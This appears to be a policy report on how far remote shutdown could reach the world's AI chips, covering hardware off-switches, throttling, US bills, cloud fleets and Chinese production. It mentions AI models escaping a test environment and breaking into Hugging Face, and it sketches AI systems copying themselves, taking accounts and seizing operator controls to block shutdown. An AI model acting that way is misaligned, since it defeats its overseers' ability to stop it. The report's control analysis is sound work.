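Firmware licensing has few checks, and an attacker who defeats one may unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes to remove that weakness by spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, and renews it separately through the same random-number exchange.

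Each block also does a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would therefore have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of success with each block and needed to bypass 5,000, the chance of ending up with a working chip would be 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

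That calculation treats the blocks as independent, but they might not be. A mistake in the shared design or a break in the cryptography could defeat all of them at once. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip, including some with different cryptography and some with none. In the main design, the public key used to check signatures is part of the circuit, so the chip holds no secret to steal. The regulator's private key would still be a target, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to use it jointly and giving different batches of chips different keys.

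The blocks would take up little room on the chip. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But with 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, a million chips would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Each renewal would also send roughly 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which could worry operators of data centres that are cut off from outside networks for security.

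None of this can be added to a chip that has left the factory, because the blocks are part of its circuitry. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Based on older Epoch AI data, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the previous generation in frontier AI development, which gives 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. The older chips would still work after that. They would be uncompetitive for training the most advanced models, but a dangerous system might not need the best hardware.

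### FlexHEG and hardware throttling

A broader proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor next to the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the second processor a guarantee processor. It can prove facts about how the chip is being used, such as the amount of computing in a training run, without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence. In one version, it would block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months.

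If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The designers deliberately left no way to trigger this from outside, so an authority ordering an emergency stop would have to rely on licences or updates.

FlexHEG might extend coverage to existing chips without relying on their built-in security. Petrie and Aarne describe versions that technicians could plug into a spare slot in a server or fit in place of its network card. They warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate such an add-on from the chip, so it would need its own secure enclosure. Technicians would have to work on every machine, but this should cost far less than replacing the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 5% would be acceptable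 if regulation required it, which would be $6 billion on the same hardware.

They wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security. A prototype that measures power use exists, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated FlexHEG as needing research and development.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues propose slowing AI down instead of stopping it. They object that a full shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chips and creates a single point of failure. Their controls would restrict a GPU's access to its own fast memory. In simulations of an A100, cutting one form of this access to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and speeds settled within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction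 of a second.

Shrinking the chip's main cache slowed the stage in which a language model processes a prompt, but barely affected the stage in which it generates the answer. Adding delay to the cache slowed generation but had little effect on prompt processing. An authority would therefore need to combine controls to slow both stages. The experiments only tested running finished models, so they don't show how well throttling would slow training.

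Throttling also needs new chips, and the proposal assumes that attackers can't alter the chip and that some other system supplies a trustworthy trigger. A throttled chip would not count as covered here, because it keeps running. At an 80% reduction, 5,000 chips could still do as much work as 1,000 unrestricted ones. The slowdown might allow time for an investigation, but it would not stop a system that was already dangerous at low speed.

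### Reach against strength

| Design | Chips it could reach | Estimated delay | Strength against tampering | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | New chips, and sold chips with the right features | About 1 year at best | Limited by existing hardware | Design on paper |
| FlexHEG add-on | New and sold chips, after physical work | No firm estimate | Depends on the enclosure | Partial prototype |
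| FlexHEG built in | Future chips | 1–4 years to enter new designs | Potentially high | Needs research |
| Embedded off-switch | Future chips | 1–4 years to enter new designs | Potentially very high | Design on paper |
| Throttling | Future chips | No firm estimate | Assumes an unaltered chip | Simulation |

Petrie sees firmware licensing as a first step towards a hardware switch, since both could use the same legal rules and approval process. Starting early could help a lot. In the earlier example, a law passes at the start of 2027 but the feature appears only in new chips from 2029, so coverage at the start of 2029 would be zero, with 372 million H100e already sold.

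Suppose Nvidia has licensing firmware ready at the start of 2028, when the total is 143 million H100e. If two-thirds of that compute qualifies and owners update 80% of it, the update would cover about 76 million. If Nvidia also supplies two-thirds of the compute sold during 2028, all with the firmware installed, that would add about 153 million. Coverage at the start of 2029 would be about 62%, leaving 143 million H100e uncovered.

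The 62% figure holds only if nobody defeats the firmware, which is more plausible for some owners than for others. Petrie thinks physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A large cloud company that faces inspections would also struggle to hide such an effort. A government with its own laboratories and no fear of discovery would face fewer obstacles, and the firmware design offers little assurance against it.

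## Which chips the US bills of 2025 and 2026 would reach

Few owners would install licensing firmware, and few makers would build in a switch, unless a law required it. Neither of the two bills in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would require a remote-disable feature in any chip. The Chip Security Act would regulate AI chips only to find out whether exported ones have been diverted. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown capability, but the duty would fall on companies that run AI services.

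### Products and places in the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips. A House version followed a week later, with Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster among its sponsors. The text has changed a good deal since, and in June 2026 Huizenga proposed a longer version for the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

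Both texts define the products by their export-control class, a code that the US Commerce Department uses to decide which goods need a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists classes 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers, along with any classes that replace them. Huizenga's text adds 5A002.z and "functionally equivalent" items, but limits the list to products designed or marketed for data centres. It also excludes central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. The bill calls the listed products "covered", whether or not they have a remote-disable feature.

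The duty applies only when someone exports a listed chip from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Huizenga's text includes a statement that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The bill would therefore impose no duty on a company that filled a data centre in Texas with listed chips.

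The bill could reach some older chips when they are resold abroad, because a transfer triggers the duty regardless of when the chip was first sold. An older GPU in a Malaysian data centre could stay there unchanged, but if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, that sale would probably count as a transfer and the chip would have to meet the requirement. Commerce could also check who owns an exported chip and where it is, and neither text sets a cut-off date for that power.

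Applying the bill only to exported chips would keep coverage low even if it did require a remote-disable feature. If a quarter of new compute went abroad, every exported chip complied and total compute grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, coverage would be about 24% after three years, and new sales alone could never raise it above 25%. The large data centres inside the United States would not be covered.

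### Location verification as a legal duty

The Senate bill of 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every listed chip before export, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) set the same duty and deadline. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Kuala Lumpur can reply within 10 milliseconds, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26.

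Huizenga's text gives Commerce a year and a wider choice of mechanisms. Each exported chip needs a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce names. The signed exchange with a server is one option. Others are periodic audits at the buyer's site and periodic statements by a US company, or another firm Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) similarly lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities under an earlier committee version.

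An owner could therefore comply without any change to the chip. Huizenga's text also does not direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This approach works for chips already designed, but the bill would do little to bring about the kind of switch that Petrie wants built into the silicon.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Commerce decided that tracking was infeasible for some chips, it could use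 audits instead and leave those chips unchanged.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee version of the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound unless Commerce requires surprise visits in its rules.

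Commerce's choice of mechanism could affect a later attempt at remote shutdown. A chip that answers a location server needs an identity that outsiders can check and firmware that its owner can't easily replace, and offline licensing needs both too. If Commerce chose server checks, exported chips would already have some of the features that licensing requires, whereas an audit regime would add nothing to the chip.

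### The kill-switch clause and the study of further mechanisms

Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The 2025 Senate bill has no such clause, and the two texts also differ in how they treat mechanisms that Commerce might add later.

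| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First duty | Location verification, within 180 days | A check against diversion, within one year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year, with the Defense Department | Within two years, then yearly for three years, with the State, Defense and Energy departments |
| Checks on what a chip is computing | The study must examine them | Not listed |
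| Changes to how smuggled chips function | The study must examine them | Not listed |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it within two years | It may require it within two years |
| Kill-switch clause | No | Yes |

The Senate bill came closest to requiring a remote-disable feature. It called for a study that covered ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to mean either reduced performance or a kill switch. Even on that reading, the bill only required studying a switch for chips that had gone abroad. The paper also noted that the House bill of 2025 gave the study to Commerce alone, while the Senate bill included the Defense Department.

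Huizenga's list still ends with any other method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so a study could in principle return to the subject. But if the bill became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2028 for the first study and until the end of 2030 to impose anything that came out of it.

The clause in Huizenga's text prevents anyone from reading the bill as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid one, and a neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's other export-control powers. A future administration might argue that those older powers were enough to require one. Chipmakers could reasonably reply that Congress had singled out kill switches as something it was not asking for. Supporters describe the clause as a firmer limit. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), in its summary of the March committee version, said it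 ensures that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

### Status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. The Senate's version was expected to include it, according to a July news report reproduced in Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). By 11 November the Senate's version did include it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

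On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final defence package. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the measure had changed little. The bill was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. Eastland expected the bill to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, which fits the 2026 approach better than the 2025 one. Only the final text will show whether the kill-switch clause survived.

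Two other bills were due to go into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Both could change how much compute ends up in China, but neither sales restriction would give anyone the means to turn off a chip.

If the president signs the package by the end of December and Commerce takes the full year, the first requirements will start at the end of 2027. On the earlier assumptions, companies would have bought about 143 million H100e in total by then. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee version to need the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff at the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, to write rules, process licences and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include a system for controlling chips.

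### Four chips under the Chip Security Act

The answers below follow Huizenga's text.

| Chip | Would the bill reach it? | Could an authority then disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 sold in Texas in 2024 | No, unless someone exports it | No |
| New Blackwell GPU exported to Malaysia | Yes, once the rule takes effect | No |
| Consumer graphics card | No | No |
| Huawei Ascend sold in China | No | No |

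The Texas H100 would fall under the bill if its owner later sold it to a buyer abroad. The exporter would need an approved way to show that the chip had not gone to a forbidden country, and an audit or a company's statement might be enough. The chip could keep its existing firmware.

The requirement for the Blackwell GPU might depend on who runs the Malaysian data centre. A US cloud company could perhaps vouch for its own machines, while a local company might have to accept server checks. If the GPU then disappeared, the final rule might require someone to tell Commerce that a check had failed, and investigators could pursue those responsible. But the GPU would keep working wherever it had gone, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement has the same limit.

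A consumer graphics card falls outside Huizenga's text because its maker does not design or market it for data centres. This holds even if a buyer puts hundreds of the cards in a data centre. The earlier Senate bill, from 2025, has no such exclusion, so it would have required location verification on any exported card powerful enough to fall into one of the listed classes.

The bill cannot in practice reach the Ascend, because a Chinese company designs it and sells it to Chinese customers. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness, a waiver would serve national security, and other export powers have not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that escape the rules. Large sales of Ascends could therefore lead Commerce to drop the requirement for American chips too.

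### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as a duty on the developers of the most powerful AI systems, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) puts the duty on operators. It applies only to a company that runs a large AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earns at least $500 million a year from it, counting its affiliates.

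Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, that is 40 million hours, or about 18,500 H100s running for 90 days. Many developers meet both tests because they sell access to their own models. A developer that only published a model for others to download would not meet both, but a company that hosted the same model and earned enough from it could. The bill also exempts anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

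A company under the duty must be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to take any of these steps. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system's pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Refusing an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

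The AI Kill Switch Act sets no duty for chipmakers, so the age and make of the chip don't matter. An order could stop a model on the H100 from Texas as readily as one on a new Blackwell, provided that a company under the duty was running it. The same order could reach the GPU in Malaysia if such a company had rented it. For software these companies already have, the bill would therefore reach far more of the chips already sold than the Chip Security Act would, without waiting for anyone to replace hardware.

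The bill's weakness is that it gives the government no way to stop the machines itself if the company can't or won't carry out the order. If a system had copied itself to someone else's computers, an order to the original company would not stop the copies. In practice, the bill would not reach a graphics card in a private home or an Ascend chip in a Chinese data centre whose owner had no business in the United States.

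The bill's prospects were also poorer. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) urged Congress in August to pass it before the end of the year, but PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* still listed it in committee at the end of that month. It was not among the three measures that Eastland reported in the defence package. If it has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

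### Duties on chipmakers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can halt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. This duty applies to the AI system, and a provider can meet it in software on any chip.

The AI Emergency Button Act and a California executive order, both from September 2026, would increase the number of chips a remote shutdown could reach only if they required chip designers to supply a remote-disable feature and owners to keep it switched on, in the United States as well as abroad. A duty on developers or operators would work through a company's own controls, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, and would leave that number unchanged.

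## Chips that Google and Amazon build, and the large cloud fleets

A law that puts a duty on chipmakers has to define who counts as one. Google and Amazon design AI accelerators, but until 2026 they kept them in their own data centres and rented out time on them. A rule that covered only Nvidia's products, or applied only when a maker sells or exports a chip, would miss nearly all of this hardware, which made up about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The companies that run these chips can already turn them off, though, so a remote-disable feature may be less necessary.

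### How many TPUs and Trainiums there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Including its Nvidia GPUs, Google had about 5 million H100e in total, more than any other company.

Epoch AI estimates these sales indirectly. According to its *Methodology*, it starts from Broadcom's AI revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025, including roughly $12 billion from Google's chips. It divides that Google revenue by an estimated price per chip, which ranges from about $4,100 for the TPU v6e to $12,000 for the v7, so the result depends heavily on which generation Broadcom was making in each quarter. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, its estimate of total TPU compute rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%, according to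 its *Changelog*.

The Amazon figure is firmer because it comes from the company's own count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, or about 0.9 million H100e. In February 2026, Amazon described these chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. Epoch AI suggests that this ambiguity and the date of the statement could put the figure off by perhaps 10%. The figure excludes the newer Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, and Amazon's older chips. There may be between 200,000 and a million older chips, but they are so much weaker that a million would add only about 0.2 million H100e.

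TPUs and Trainium2s therefore had a combined capacity of about 4.9 million H100e, or 24% of the 20.5 million sold by the end of 2025. The share ranges from 20% to 26% across the TPU interval.

### A duty at sale or export

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom. A factory in Taiwan makes them, and Google installs them in its own data centres. Google pays Broadcom, so a law could treat the delivery as a sale, but only if its drafters had thought of this case. A duty on exports from the United States would not apply to a chip that went from Taiwan to a Google data centre in Ohio and stayed there. Amazon's chips are even further from an ordinary sale, because its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs them.

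A rule could avoid the problem by applying when someone puts an accelerator into service, regardless of who made it or whether anyone paid for it. Google and Amazon would then have to write their own licensing firmware. Google may already have some of the technology this requires. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks the location of its TPUs across its data centres to protect against theft. This suggests that Google can communicate with its chips in the field.

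When the same company makes and operates the chips, as Google does with its TPUs, a remote-disable feature would add little to the control the company already has if it also held the key. If Google refused to shut down its TPUs, the feature would help only if a regulator or some other outside party held the key.

### Sales to outside customers in 2026

Google owned every TPU through 2025. Anthropic then ordered $21 billion worth of TPU v7 chips from Broadcom, whose chief executive spoke in March 2026 of supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPU compute that year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures converts this into about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the TPUs Epoch expected Broadcom to make in 2026. Together they would equal about 1.4 million H100e.

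Google itself first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026 (Ghoshal 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Alphabet's finance chief did not name the customers and expected to book more of the revenue in 2027. Meta is one outside user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. By the third quarter, Alphabet's management listed TPU sales among the reasons its cloud business had grown (Asianet Newsable 2026, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*).

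Google still keeps most of its TPUs. In August the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of them in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. At 600,000 v7 chips per gigawatt, those sales would equal about 0.4 million and 4.4 million H100e. The 2027 sales would be only about 5% of the AI compute sold that year if the world total grew by a factor of 2.6.

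In October, Oracle announced that it would rent out TPUs from 2027, and OpenAI reportedly planned to buy some, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh also found in Anthropic's filing for its share offering $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems, arranged through Broadcom. A lease may not count as a sale, so a law that mentioned only sales could miss one of the largest outside users of TPUs. An export rule would not help much either, since Anthropic said in April that the "vast majority" of a further expansion, which CNBC put at 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, would be in the United States (ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*).

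Amazon was further behind. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon was in early talks to sell Trainium chips to other companies' data centres, but Digital Applied's *Amazon May Sell Its AI Chips* (2026) said that Amazon had signed no deals.

Selling these chips to outside customers brings more of them under a rule that applies at sale. It also means Google may no longer be able to switch off a TPU on its own, because the chip is in someone else's building.

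### Who owns the compute

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share came to about 14.5 million H100e. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e, counting chips waiting for installation, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 550,000. Together, these seven US companies owned about 78% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies had bought just over 5% through official channels. The rest belonged to dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by non-US governments, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own machines.

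The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia said hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that other customers led the growth.

Ownership is also only a rough guide to who could stop a system. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch counts rented compute as the cloud company's and does not track which country a chip is in. Several companies may also partly control the same machine. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle reportedly buys, in a data centre at least partly owned by two other firms. OpenAI could stop its own programs there and Oracle could cut off OpenAI, but someone else might control the building's power.

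### What an operator can do without a chip feature

An operator can stop an AI system in several ways, on chips of any age or make.

| Measure | What it does | What else it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the job | Scheduling software ends the programs that run the model | Very little | The system starts again on other machines |
| Revoke access | The user's accounts and keys no longer work | Other work under the same accounts | The system has stolen or created other accounts |
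| Isolate the cluster | Network equipment blocks traffic in and out | Every service that depends on those connections | The model keeps running inside |
| Cut the power | The machines go off | Everything on the same circuit or in the same building | Backup batteries and generators take over |

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that customer. If an AI agent has escaped from its test environment without the company noticing, stopping it may take several broader measures and more coordination between the people who control them. Someone has to find out where the activity is coming from, choose the least disruptive way to stop it, contact whoever controls that mechanism, and then check that it worked.

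A remote-disable feature would speed up only the last step, stopping the chips. It would not help anyone notice the incident or identify the right chips. In the Hugging Face break-in, one set of controls had already failed before the question of a shutdown arose. An authority able to disable every chip remotely would still have needed to know which ones to stop, unless it was prepared to stop them all.

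### Refusal and compromise

The case for relying on operators is that their controls already exist and work on legacy chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. These controls also avoid the single point of failure that a shutdown key would create, and all five hyperscalers are US companies, so a US order could reach them.

Operators may have strong financial reasons to refuse or delay a shutdown order. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $330 million a day, while the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine is $20 million a day. Much of Google's cloud revenue is unrelated to AI accelerators, and an order would rarely require a complete shutdown, but losing even a tenth of its daily cloud revenue would cost Google more than the fine.

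Refusal is less likely to matter when the company that developed the model doesn't own the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a cloud company could stop a model even if its developer objected. The cloud company would be acting against one of its largest customers, but either company could stop the model. Google has no such outside check on its own models. Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses slightly under half of Google's compute, which would be more than 2 million H100e. Anthropic would also lose this check on any machines it came to own and run itself.

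The other danger is that an intruder, human or AI, takes over the operator's control systems. Job scheduling, user accounts, network equipment and many power controls depend on software, and an intruder with administrator access might disable them or lock out the staff. Staff could still open circuit breakers by hand, provided the operator is willing and knows where the AI system is running. This would be slower and more disruptive than a shutdown through software, especially if the AI system were running in many buildings.

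An intruder who controlled the network could also block a shutdown command sent to the chips. Offline licensing would avoid that problem, but a 30-day licence could take almost a month to expire, and staff with access to the building could cut the power much sooner.

For the hyperscalers, then, a chip shutdown feature is mainly a backup in case a company won't act or has lost control of its sites. It would be more useful for the smaller owners, who held about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, because an authority may not know who they are or have legal power over them.

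### Coverage with and without operator shutdown

At the end of 2025, an authority could have stopped none of the world's AI compute without operator shutdown. If operator shutdown counts and all five hyperscalers would act, it could have stopped 71%. Adding CoreWeave and xAI raises this to 78%. If only Google failed to act, the share for the five hyperscalers would fall from 71% to 46%.

The next table compares this with the situation three years after a law requires the feature. It assumes, as before, that total compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and that 90% of new compute subject to the law complies. It also assumes that the hyperscalers' share of compute and the makers' shares of sales stay the same. In the last row, the law exempts all TPUs and Trainiums.

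| Situation | Chip feature only | Chip feature or operator, all five act | Chip feature or operator, Google does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, no feature | 0% | 71% | 46% |
| After three years, in-house chips included | 85% | 96% | 92% |
| After three years, in-house chips exempt | 65% | 96% | 75% |

When every hyperscaler cooperates, the exemption makes no difference, because the exempt chips are all in fleets that their operators would turn off. When Google does not act, the exemption lowers the total from 92% to 75%, and nearly all of the difference is TPUs in Google's own data centres. Applying the law to TPUs sold to outside customers in 2026 would recover only a little of this. If those sales made up 15% of TPUs, coverage from the chip feature alone would rise from 65% to about 67%.

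## Huawei, other makers outside the United States, and smuggled Nvidia chips

Neither a US law nor a request to a US cloud company would reliably stop AI chips inside China. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, that is less than any of the leading US hyperscalers owned, and China's share had fallen over time.

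The figure counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but leaves out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Leaving out the rented capacity matters less, because a remote-disable feature works the same way whoever rents the chip. If the United States required the feature on exported chips, it could shut down a Blackwell GPU in a Malaysian data centre even if a Chinese company was renting it.

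According to Epoch AI's quarterly table, Huawei added about 0.18 million H100e in 2024 and 0.53 million in 2025, or 0.71 million in total. Its Ascend 910C chip accounts for 0.50 million of that. The table also attributes 0.38 million H100e to the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Together, Huawei's chips and these three Nvidia models make up 5.3% of the corrected world total, which matches the published share.

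The Huawei figure is less certain. Most analysts put 2024 production of the older Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 chips, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000. For 2025, Epoch AI relies mainly on the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated about 800,000 Ascends of both types. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. If the total were only 200,000, China's share of the world's compute would be about 3.5%.

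### Chinese production in 2026

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the extremes of the estimates. The newest model, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

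Bloomberg reported in 2025 that, under an earlier plan, Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025). A die is a single piece of silicon. The 910C and the 950 each contain two computing dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 of these chips.

Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. It aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it competes with Huawei and smartphone makers for space in the same factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI counts Cambricon's main chip as about 0.26 H100e, so the full target would equal roughly 130,000 H100e.

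| Source of China's compute | End of 2025 (million H100e) | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| Nvidia's versions for China | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

If Cambricon meets its target and Nvidia makes no legal sales to China in 2026, as assumed in the table, China's compute would nearly double in a year. Its share of the world total would still fall to about 4%, because the total would grow faster, to about 55 million H100e.

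Hygon, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI accelerators, but Epoch AI's database doesn't include them. If the makers missing from the table together added as much compute as Huawei in 2026, China's total would reach 3 million H100e, or 5.5% of the world's.

### Limits on chip factories and memory

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's newest processors without the most advanced lithography machines, which US-led export controls keep out of China. SMIC gets substantially fewer working dies from each silicon wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

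Even so, SMIC may have enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Ascend production needed at most 20,000 wafers a month.

Memory is harder to obtain. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. South Korean companies dominate the HBM market, and US controls bar them from selling their latest products to Huawei. Huawei has designed one version of the 950 around slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and this version accounts for half of its 2026 output.

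Huawei also used foreign parts. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies by getting around export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stocks of foreign processors and memory in 2026. Epoch's breakdown implies that about 510,000 of Huawei's chips that year contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and supply roughly two-fifths of its compute for the year.

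If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. On the earlier growth assumption, companies would buy 88 million H100e in 2027. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of that, Huawei would add about 0.6 million at 1% of Nvidia's output, or 2.3 million at 4%. China's total at the end of 2027 would then be between 2.7 and 4.5 million H100e, not counting new chips from other Chinese makers. That would be only 2–3% of the world's compute, but a remote shutdown would miss more machines than in 2026.

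Huawei expects to release its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). But the company also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

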